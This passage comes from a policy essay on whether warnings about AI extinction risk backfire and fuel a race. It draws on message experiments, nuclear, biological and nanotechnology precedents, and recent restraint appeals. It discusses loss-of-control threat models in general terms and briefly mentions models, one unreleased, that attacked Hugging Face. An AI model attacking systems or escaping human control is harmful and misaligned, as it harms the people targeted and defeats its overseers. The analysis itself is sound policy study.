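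Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a stricter conclusion in 2013, from a much smaller set of experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and measured what people did. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only among people who believed they could do something effective about it. The two reviews disagree about whether fear works on its own, but both suggest that a warning should include something effective that people can do.

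This casts some doubt on Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of their result, which is that people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and health campaigns often talk about death with some success. A simpler explanation is that smokers can act on a warning by quitting, while someone frightened of superintelligence can only sign a petition and may doubt that it will make any difference. If so, the problem is less the subject than what campaigners ask people to do. Researchers could test this by giving some readers only a warning about extinction and others the same warning plus an action that has a good chance of working.

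Research on fear appeals also suggests one way a warning could feed a race. Frightened people look for something they can do that seems likely to help. Most people can at best write to a representative. But a billionaire or a leading engineer could also start a careful AI company, which may well look more effective. Altman and Musk did this when they founded OpenAI. No experiment has tested whether wealthy or skilled listeners generally react this way. If they do, a campaigner addressing them needs to offer an action that looks better than building AI.

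### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some people also object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A writer in Undark suspects that AI companies give such warnings partly for this reason, since pointing to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *PNAS*) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe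 throughout.

This is good evidence because it comes from large randomised experiments by researchers who don't seem to like the extinction story. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, quotes Hoes calling that story "sci-fi doom". A statement from the University of Zurich, where both work, quotes Gilardi saying the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

However, people can worry about several harms at once more easily than a government can pass laws on all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked for such effects and found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms.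 Attention to those harms hadn't fallen as discussion of extinction grew, and in some cases it had risen, though it might otherwise have risen faster. But critics who say that discussion of extinction has crowded out other subjects should be able to point to a law or a grant that it displaced.

### What the tests don't ask

A message could do well in all of these tests and still encourage a race. The researchers asked whether people had become worried or willing to sign something, but they generally didn't ask whether people had become more eager for companies to build AI faster.

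Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to three groups. One group read that AI can save energy in buildings and help monitor the environment, another read that AI uses as much energy as some countries, and the third read nothing. Participants then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100.

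| Outcome | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The economists write in their summary that good news lowered support for regulation, but the combined result just missed the usual threshold for significance, even on a test for a change in only one direction. The effect was also small. People who read nothing scored about 42 on the regulation question, so most readers of the good news probably still favoured regulation. The rise in support for subsidies is much clearer, but the subsidies were for heating and cooling equipment, which has little to do with the pace of AI development.

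The result most relevant to a race may be that good news about AI that saves energy in buildings also made people more willing to pay for an unrelated chatbot subscription. People apparently think of AI as one thing, so praise for one kind of AI may bring customers and money to another. Bad news about one kind of AI also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general.

Frightening news about AI won't necessarily slow a race, because some dangerous abilities are also signs of power. A listener can be alarmed that a model is able to design a nerve agent and also want that ability, as with a developer's warning about its own model. Heavy energy use, by contrast, is a drawback that nobody wants, like a car's poor mileage.

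The side effects of talking about AI risk differ a good deal depending on which harm is discussed. No experiment has measured these effects, so the table gives rough guesses based on how listeners reacted in earlier cases.

| Harm | What it suggests about AI | Likely remedy | Who might want more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water use | It is expensive to run | Limits on data centres | Hardly anyone |
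| Bias | It is unreliable | Audits, bans on some uses | Hardly anyone |
| Harm to children | It is persuasive and badly supervised | Age limits, lawsuits | Few people |
| Job losses | It can do people's work | Retraining, taxes | Employers and investors |
| New weapons | It has military value | Testing, secrecy, export controls | Security officials |
| Extinction | It could outdo humanity at everything | Strict limits or a halt | Anyone who thinks he can control it |

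Job losses are an awkward topic for campaigners because warnings about them do well in message tests but can also help sell AI. A company selling AI to accounting firms, for example, would like its customers to believe that AI will replace half the accountants. Energy use looks like a safer topic, and limits on data centres are the only remedy for an everyday harm that could slow AI development directly, because developers need data centres to train their models. But developers could still build them in another town or country, and the industry would certainly cite competition with China.

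A safety message can also include a policy meant to win the race. Engagious's participants supported six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Five were restraints or checks, such as government testing and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. The sixth was stronger controls on exports of AI chips, which many people support as a way to stay ahead of China. The same dial tests offer a little evidence that promises of AI's benefits don't always excite people, since participants didn't believe many of the claims in an optimistic script about what AI would do for health, food and the economy. But investors who doubt that AI will greatly extend lives could still expect it to make labour cheaper.

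### Whether the remedy would fit the danger

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use everyday harms to win rules that would also help prevent a catastrophe. Their example is teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and a government could later use the same measures against greater dangers. They admit that the campaign might stall after winning a shallow rule, such as an age limit for chatbots.

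Earlier campaigns show why this might happen. An article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes resistance to AI as scattered and local, with people fighting specific harms rather than the larger risks. Once a city bans facial recognition, the residents who wanted the ban have little reason to keep campaigning.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is more hopeful, pointing out that climate campaigners successfully connected immediate harms such as traffic pollution with long-term warming. But traffic fumes and global warming both come from burning fuel, so people who want clean air and people who want a stable climate will often support the same measures. The connection between a chatbot that harms a child and an AI that escapes human control is looser. Both may result from companies releasing products before they understand them, and a law about testing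 could help with both, but an age limit helps only with the harm to children.

Even a good law on testing before release could miss the worst case, in which a dangerous AI does its damage while it is still inside the company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a check on finished products might not have stopped that model. A campaign that starts from harm to customers naturally leads to rules about products. Campaigners would also have to ask for rules on training and internal use, and it would be hard to explain why those are needed without mentioning loss of control.

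Leading with everyday harms can also look evasive. If a campaigner talks about jobs for a year and a journalist then finds out that she mainly wants to prevent extinction, her supporters may feel used, and her opponents will say she hid her real aim because it sounded mad. Trippenbach and colleagues avoid the charge of secrecy by publishing their strategy, though this also gives opponents something to quote. The problem is smaller for people who really do care about jobs or children too. They can say so, then add that they fear something else even more, which is roughly the order Engagious recommends.

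### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for stating the danger of extinction openly. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky say that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims its makers never intended. They believe it would kill everybody in pursuing those aims, whether its makers were American or Chinese, careful or reckless. They think the only adequate remedy is for governments to agree to stop all attempts to build one.

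If they are right, a campaign about jobs could get everything it asked for and still not prevent everyone from dying. Lost jobs may justify taxes and retraining, but they hardly justify a worldwide halt. Officials who hear only about jobs will prepare for unemployment and won't understand why anyone is asking for a halt. Soares also thinks that people make the danger sound less believable when they are embarrassed about it. In a 2025 essay, he urged people who work on AI policy to say what they actually believe, because listeners notice the embarrassment.

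The plain version also has an advantage that the message tests don't measure. With most of the other harms, the right company or country might still get the benefits of AI and avoid the damage. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" rules this out, since *anyone* includes the listener. Someone who accepts the whole sentence has no reason to want their own side to build superintelligence first.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of how an audience responds. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. Audience members estimated, before and after, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean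 from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a frightening title. The researchers could match both surveys for only 89 of about 180 attendees, and there was no control group. One of the researchers was also the speaker, so people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. An online pilot by Noah Wilson supports the same conclusion but has similar weaknesses. His participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a persuasive text may overstate how much it changed their minds.

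Even so, a change from 50% to 70% could matter a great deal in a race. In Katja Grace's game, with its invented payoffs, a 50% chance of destruction meant that you had to be more than 80% sure the other side would hold back before doing so yourself. At 70%, building gets you −5 if the other side holds back and −8 if it builds, while holding back gets you 0 or −10 in the same two cases. You then need to be only about 29% sure. So a plain warning that convinces both sides the risk is higher could make an agreement much easier, even if neither thinks disaster is certain.

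Someone may accept most of Soares's argument, including that superintelligence would be powerful enough to kill everyone, but think that a careful team could control it. That person may then start such a team. Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner both took the danger seriously but doubted that every builder would fail. To discourage people like them, a speaker would have to spend most of the time arguing that care won't be enough, which is the part experts dispute most.

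A poor score in a public message test doesn't settle whether to make this argument to officials, investors and engineers. A campaign that needs a million signatures has good reason to talk about children and data centres, but the few people who decide whether to build superintelligence might respond differently. One discouraging hint comes from the Harvard survey, where none of the ten attendees who rated their knowledge of the arguments as expert raised their estimate of the risk after the talk, and two lowered it.

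## What happened when people warned about other technologies

Surveys miss the few people able to build a dangerous technology, but some of them, including presidents, scientists and a terrorist leader, have left records of the warnings they heard and what they did next. A handful of such cases can show how warnings backfire and how closely the circumstances resemble those of AI, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, since anyone can pick cases to suit a conclusion.

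### The letter to Roosevelt

In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd, a refugee from the Nazis, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and Albert Einstein worked on a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. They wrote that extremely powerful bombs were "conceivable" but "much less certain" than a nuclear chain reaction (text in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Einstein (1939) was more definite about Germany, writing that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He added that the son of a senior German official had a post at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium.

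The two men also wanted the government to secure uranium ore, appoint someone to deal with the physicists and help fund the research (Library of Congress, 2020). They did not ask anyone to hold back. Most people who warn about AI want less of it, while Szilárd wanted more fission research, and soon. He chose what Karnofsky would call the competition frame, and it had the effect he wanted, so the letter isn't a case of listeners misunderstanding a plea for caution.

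| Year | Germany | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | The army takes charge of fission research | Roosevelt receives the letter and sets up a uranium committee |
| 1940 | Several small groups work towards a reactor | The American committee provides $6,000 for materials |
| 1941 | The groups continue, with modest funds | A British committee reports that a bomb is feasible, and Roosevelt approves a major effort |
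| 1942 | The army decides that a bomb won't affect the war and gives up control of the research | The US Army takes over, and the Manhattan Project begins |
| 1944–45 | Scientists still can't get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction | More than 100,000 people work on the project, which tests a bomb in July 1945 |

Szilárd's fear was reasonable in 1939, when German scientists were looking into a bomb. But the American project expanded rapidly in the same year that the German army lost interest, and the Americans didn't learn this until late 1944, when investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg. By then the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but hardly anyone followed him. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying he "would have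 never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail.

Einstein may have blamed himself too much. Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter about a conceivable bomb by forming a committee and providing $6,000. He approved a major effort only after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was practicable and might be ready in time for the war. Similarly, the largest investments in AI companies came after ChatGPT, not after the first warnings.

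Szilárd's letter is a better precedent for Aschenbrenner than for people who want to slow AI down. Szilárd had to decide without knowing how close Germany was to a bomb, and if it had been close, we would now praise his foresight. But Germany would have controlled its own bomb, and if nobody could control a superintelligence, building one before the enemy would be worth much less.

The case has a more discouraging lesson for anyone who takes a warning to security officials. Szilárd had helped to start the project, but he had almost no say in how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he collected about 70 signatures from scientists on a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. President Truman doesn't seem to have seen the petition before the bombs fell.

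### A missile gap that didn't exist

American institutions lent credibility to Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages. In November 1957, a committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon have a dangerous advantage in missiles. Over the next two years, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which would receive many of the missiles America built in response, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign.

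Satellite photographs then showed how wrong the estimates were. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its figure for the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union, which had hardly been racing in 1960, was building quickly to catch up.

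This is stronger evidence that describing a race can help cause one than anything we have about China and AI, although the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want missiles and would have built some anyway. It also shows that a mistaken estimate may be corrected too late to stop a build-up. This estimate was relatively easy to correct because analysts could count missile launchers in satellite photographs. Satellite photographs can also show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or running a video recommendation system.

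### Telling an enemy where to look

From 1939 Szilárd also urged physicists not to publish their results on fission, and by 1940 American journals were holding such papers back. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

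In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) provides a vocabulary for such cases. He defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He leaves out lies and errors because the ways they do harm are mostly obvious. He distinguishes six forms in which information can be hazardous. The AI examples in the table don't come from his paper.

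| Hazard | What causes the harm | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The full recipe for training a powerful model |
| Idea | A general idea, without the details | "Bigger language models work better" |
| Attention | Drawing attention to something already known | A speech that singles out superintelligence as the route to world power |
| Template | An example that others copy | Worried researchers who found an AI company |
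| Signalling | What speaking suggests about the speaker | Scientists who avoid the subject of extinction because cranks like it |
| Evocation | The way someone presents the content | A thrilling story about the first company to build AGI |

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by the kind of harm they do. An *enemy hazard*, for example, arises when information, such as leaked military research, makes an enemy stronger.

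An attention hazard is the easiest to overlook, because the speaker reveals nothing new. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of possible methods and must work out which are worth pursuing. A public debate about our worst vulnerabilities helps him choose, and the better we identify them, the more it helps. But clumsy attempts to suppress a subject can also backfire, since an adversary may conclude, much as Flyorov did, that anything we try so hard to hide must be valuable.

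In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-ranking leader, wrote to the group's military chief about what he had learned from a book on biological weapons. He said that the group had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant talk of how easy they were to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of the US defence secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate an anthrax attack on Washington.

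This is unusually good evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo sect's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Osama bin Laden had also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The American warnings may therefore have had more influence on which weapon the group looked into than on whether it wanted one. The programme began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and the group had to abandon its laboratory when the Americans invaded in 2001.

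Al-Zawahiri knew that many weapons were terrible. This one caught his attention because he learned from the warnings that it might be within his reach. Officials could have explained why the country needed better defences without repeatedly stressing how little an attacker would need. Similarly, people warning about AI can say that it could be catastrophic without adding that a well-funded team could build it in three years. A government or investor looking for a project will find the second claim more useful.

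*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) describes an older case in which the warning was a treaty. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that they considered the weapons useful and developed its own. The paper also describes a case of excessive caution. In 2013, researchers withheld key data because they believed they had found a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. Withholding the data limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claim.

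Lewis and colleagues point out that the right amount of openness depends on who might misuse the information. A few highly sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easy-to-find fact or will soon discover it, so sharing it helps defenders more than it helps them. Publicising the same fact is riskier when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, since many of them would never have found it themselves. The competitors in a race to AGI are few and sophisticated, and by 2026 they have all heard that AI might be powerful, so one more speech can hardly draw their attention to it. A warning could draw much more attention to the idea in 2010, when DeepMind's founders struggled to find investors who took AGI seriously.

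In the same paper, Bostrom questions whether a leader should always try to lengthen its lead. Secrets may leak faster when the gap is large, because the follower has more to learn. If so, rushing ahead may not lengthen the lead, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. He gives the example of a country already far superior in conventional weapons, which might do better not to hurry towards a fission bomb. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should go only as fast as it must. This reasoning is a problem for AI developers who argue that they need to race now so that they can be cautious later, though it depends on the leader being able to tell how far behind the others are.

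Bostrom conceded that even thinking about subjects like existential risk might do more harm than good, though he preferred to believe that it helps on balance. He published *Superintelligence* three years later.

### Nanotechnology and the value of balanced information

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". But he thought stopping research would only give others the lead, so he wanted the democracies to stay ahead and prepare defences. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 article for Wired, he asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research in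 nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics.

Joy's warning can't have started the American programme, because President Clinton had already announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Clinton asked for $495 million for its first year, up from about $270 million the government was already spending on the field. The warning may have affected later funding, but it didn't stop it, and in 2003 Congress authorised another $3.7 billion over four years.

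Drexler's influence is harder to judge. He popularised the word "nanotechnology" and testified about its promise to a Senate committee in 1992. But the programme's supporters promised better materials, electronics and medicines, and wanted little to do with self-copying machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the programme, insisted that Drexler's machines were impossible and accused him in 2003 of scaring children. Most of the money went to chemistry, physics and materials science.

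The funders kept the exciting word and dropped the dangerous part of the vision. Officials in Washington did something similar when they stopped believing that AGI was imminent but kept talking about a race. The comparison fails for the leading AI companies, though, because they openly say they are trying to build what people have warned about.

Nanotechnology also let researchers study opinion about a technology that few people had heard of. Many expected support to grow with knowledge, because people who told pollsters they knew about nanotechnology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment on 1,862 Americans. They gave some participants balanced information about the risks and benefits, and compared their opinions with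 those of participants who hadn't received it.

According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. After reading the same balanced information, they divided along the cultural lines that separate people over other technological risks, rather than converging or all becoming more favourable. Those inclined to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage tended to see the risks as greater, while those more favourable to commerce tended to see the benefits as greater.

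Kahan explains the earlier polls by saying that people who like technology learn about new technologies first. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), he says that those who thought familiarity caused the favourable opinions had been "confusing cause with effect". The same objection could also be made to RAND's finding about familiarity with AI.

The result also exposes a weakness in message tests that report only an average. Suppose a full and fair account of AI makes half its readers want strict rules and the other half want their country to win. Average support for a race might not change, even though the message would have created committed supporters on both sides. However, most people had no experience of nanotechnology in 2009, whereas millions now use AI every day, so a short text may sway them less.

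### Does good news about a remedy make people relax?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Some scientists hesitate even to discuss it because they fear that people who hear about it may feel less need to cut emissions, a problem called *moral hazard*. The closest parallel in AI is good news about safety. If a company announces progress in controlling its models, listeners may decide that everyone can now develop AI faster.

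Early studies mostly asked people how they thought they would respond, and some found signs of moral hazard. This method is weak, because many people agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Experiments that compare readers of different texts have produced a more reassuring picture, with some exceptions:

- In 2019 researchers found that a highly optimistic description of geoengineering could make Americans less supportive of policies to cut emissions.
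- Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, found no such fall when the description was balanced.
- An experiment on 2,284 Americans gave participants real money and recorded what they donated to climate charities and whether they clicked on links to climate petitions. Information about geoengineering had no detectable effect.
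- The largest test, on Facebook, involved about 340,000 people. Compared with ordinary climate messages, messages about geoengineering or about removing carbon dioxide from the air made little difference to support for a large environmental charity, except when the messenger or wording was extreme.

Cherry and colleagues had people play a game in which members of a group chose how much to invest in cutting emissions to avoid a shared loss. The group setting matters because one country could use geoengineering without asking the others. Players invested more when geoengineering was available. Perhaps players who expected another member to use it alone tried harder to make it unnecessary. But a game with small stakes is a poor guide to what governments would do.

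In 2025 reviewers still called the evidence on moral hazard inconclusive, because some studies find it, some find no effect and others find that people become more willing to cut emissions. On average, the effect on the public seems to be small unless someone oversells the remedy. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that research can reduce the danger. It cites ocean fertilisation (adding iron to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide), which lost favour after field tests. The article advocates more geoengineering research, but its example is fair, because people can place too much hope in an untested remedy and a test may show its limits.

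None of this evidence shows what happened to emissions. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that the effect would be hard to determine even afterwards. The same is true of the effect of AI warnings on investment. Companies may also be more likely than ordinary citizens to misuse good news. An oil company could cite geoengineering when lobbying, even if hearing about it influenced no one in these experiments. An AI company could do the same with its safety research, and has a stronger reason to oversell it because it sells the product that the research is supposed to make safe.

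The experiments would be easy to repeat for AI. Researchers could tell half of their participants about real progress in AI safety, then ask everyone how fast companies should develop AI. They could also vary how confidently they describe that progress, since the optimistic and extreme descriptions had the unwanted effect in the climate studies.

### The Pentagon and the climate doubters

Some climate advocates hoped to reach conservatives by presenting global warming as a threat to national security, as some people concerned about AI have done with AI. In December 2010 Teresa Myers and her colleagues tested this approach on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They had already sorted the participants into six groups by their views on climate change, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". Each person read one of three articles of about 610 words, which had the same structure but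 stressed either the environment, public health or national security. Each article described the risks of climate change and the benefits of acting on it. Participants then clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful and those that made them angry.

The health article produced the most hope and the least anger overall, and the security article did the opposite. Dismissive readers were the angriest, and both they and "doubtful" readers reacted most angrily to the security article. Both groups lean conservative, so the message did worst with the people advocates had hoped it would win over. The two sentences that irritated these readers most were both about security. In one, a Pentagon review called global warming a "key issue", and in the other, advocates called limiting it a "win-win" for the climate and national security.

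The researchers suggest that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to win them over to a cause they rejected. Or they may not have believed the claim. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only 352 participants were doubtful or dismissive, and roughly 110 of them read the security article. The experiment also measured which sentences annoyed people, but not whether they became less willing to support a climate policy.

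Later research has not settled the question. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* compared three kinds of security message and found that the one about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect, raising support among Republicans and lowering it among Democrats. *Speaking Through Security or Health* (2021), which presents another experiment with 1,115 participants, describes the evidence that security messages can persuade sceptics as much more mixed than the evidence for health messages.

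Most such experiments also leave out opposing messages. Another group of researchers tested four arguments for climate action, including security and health, alongside a message denying that humans cause climate change. The denial lowered belief in climate change, particularly among conservatives, so testing the arguments without it probably overstates how well they would work in a real campaign. AI safety advocates who bring up China can expect opposing messages to weaken their case too, as the fight over SB 1047 suggests.

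The climate studies are a reasonable guide to whether security language persuades people and whom it annoys, but they provide little evidence about whether it encourages a race. A general who hears that AI is a security threat may well want more AI, whereas the same warning about the climate gives him no reason to want more warming, because a country gains no weapon by emitting the most carbon dioxide.

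Energy dependence is a closer parallel to the AI problem. Someone who worries about foreign oil can support wind farms or domestic drilling. He would see both as making the country more secure, but drilling would do nothing to cut emissions. When advocates appeal to a second goal, some listeners will pursue it in ways that don't serve the first.

### Warnings that people heeded

Some warnings worked. In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger of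 each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into guidelines for the research it funded.

The people giving this warning also wanted to do the experiments, so the message went straight to those who had to act on it. They asked for a short, specific pause. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public money, which gave the government a simple way to enforce the rules. Waiting meant they lost some time and perhaps some credit for a discovery, but no one thought the first laboratory to finish would dominate the world.

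AI developers today answer to investors, and many believe that much depends on who finishes first. Even in biology, the agreement covered only those who wanted to be careful. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was secretly starting a large programme to apply the new genetics to weapons.

Lewis and colleagues describe a later pause that also had limited results. In 2011 two laboratories reported experiments suggesting that a deadly form of bird flu could become transmissible between people. A US government advisory board recommended that the researchers not publish, and a moratorium on this type of research followed. The moratorium eventually ended for most of the work, and new policies required officials to examine proposed experiments before funding them. The controversy also showed potential attackers which research the experts considered most dangerous,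 so even a warning that produced restraint carried an attention hazard.

The campaign against nuclear testing achieved more, even though the governments it opposed were already in a race. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists in St Louis began collecting baby teeth and found that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was building up in children's bodies. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests that autumn. The Soviet Union resumed them in 1961 and the United States followed, but in August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

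We can't tell how much the campaigners contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers, and by then they had learned much of what they wanted from tests in the atmosphere. But Kennedy argued for the treaty partly as the campaigners had, telling Americans that fallout threatened their children.

The campaigners' subject was also hard to turn into a reason for racing. A government told that hydrogen bombs were terrible could want more of them, but no one wanted strontium-90 in children's teeth. Warnings about AI's energy use have the same advantage, unlike warnings about superintelligence.

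The treaty stopped the fallout, but the arms race largely continued. The three countries moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. The treaty didn't cover underground tests because the countries couldn't agree on inspections. A ban on atmospheric tests didn't need inspections, because each side could detect those explosions from outside the other's territory. Training a superintelligence would leave no trace in another country's air, so a ban on it would probably need the kind of inspections that the superpowers couldn't agree on in 1963.

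## Framings that ask for restraint

Campaigners against nuclear testing asked governments to stop one activity, and each country could tell from a distance whether the others had stopped. People who want restraint in AI have no request that simple, so they have tried several framings. Some say that nobody can win the race. Others ask developers to pause, slow down, or meet safety standards like those for cars and medicines. Still others describe AI as a threat to every country.

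Appeals for restraint are meant to change what listeners believe about the prize for winning the AI race, the rival, the danger, or what anyone can do. Five public appeals since 2023 give a rough idea of how they work in practice.

| Appeal | Request | Some of the people behind it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI in July |
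| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | The United States adopted no prohibition |
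| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies | Heads of the largest developers endorsed a slower pace in September |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies, limits agreed among democracies, and talks with authoritarian states | Amodei | President Trump refused to slow down, but the White House obtained a voluntary safety accord |

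AI systems improved enormously between the first appeal and the last. If company heads reacted differently in 2026, that improvement may have influenced them more than the appeal's wording did.

### "A race no one wins"

People who use this message want listeners to stop believing that winning the race would bring a prize. In Katja Grace's version, the winner may be the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States not to provoke "a race that all humanity could lose". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

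Rendall and colleagues give three reasons against racing: America might lose, a race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of AI altogether. A determined competitor could accept the first two and still favor racing. The risk of losing may make him want America to go faster, and the risk of war may make him want it to arm or to race in secret. But if he believes that humanity could lose control of AI, he has no reason to want to finish first.

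Nobody appears to have tested this message by itself. The closest evidence is Zhang and Dafoe's article about the risk of war, which reduced support for military AI slightly at best, and the Harvard talk, after which the audience thought a catastrophe was more likely. Neither study measured whether people still wanted to win the race.

A speaker who says that nobody can win the AI race still describes AI as a contest. Listeners will probably remember the race but not the rest of the message, and an opponent can accept the description and dispute only the claim that nobody can win. On 29 September 2026 Trump said, "You're going to have a winner and a loser," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

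Amodei keeps the word "race" but tries to change what companies compete for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he explains how his "race to the top" works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which suggests people had understood it that way. He also admits the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

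Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices on offer are far from adequate, so he considers this a bad bargain.

### Pause or stop

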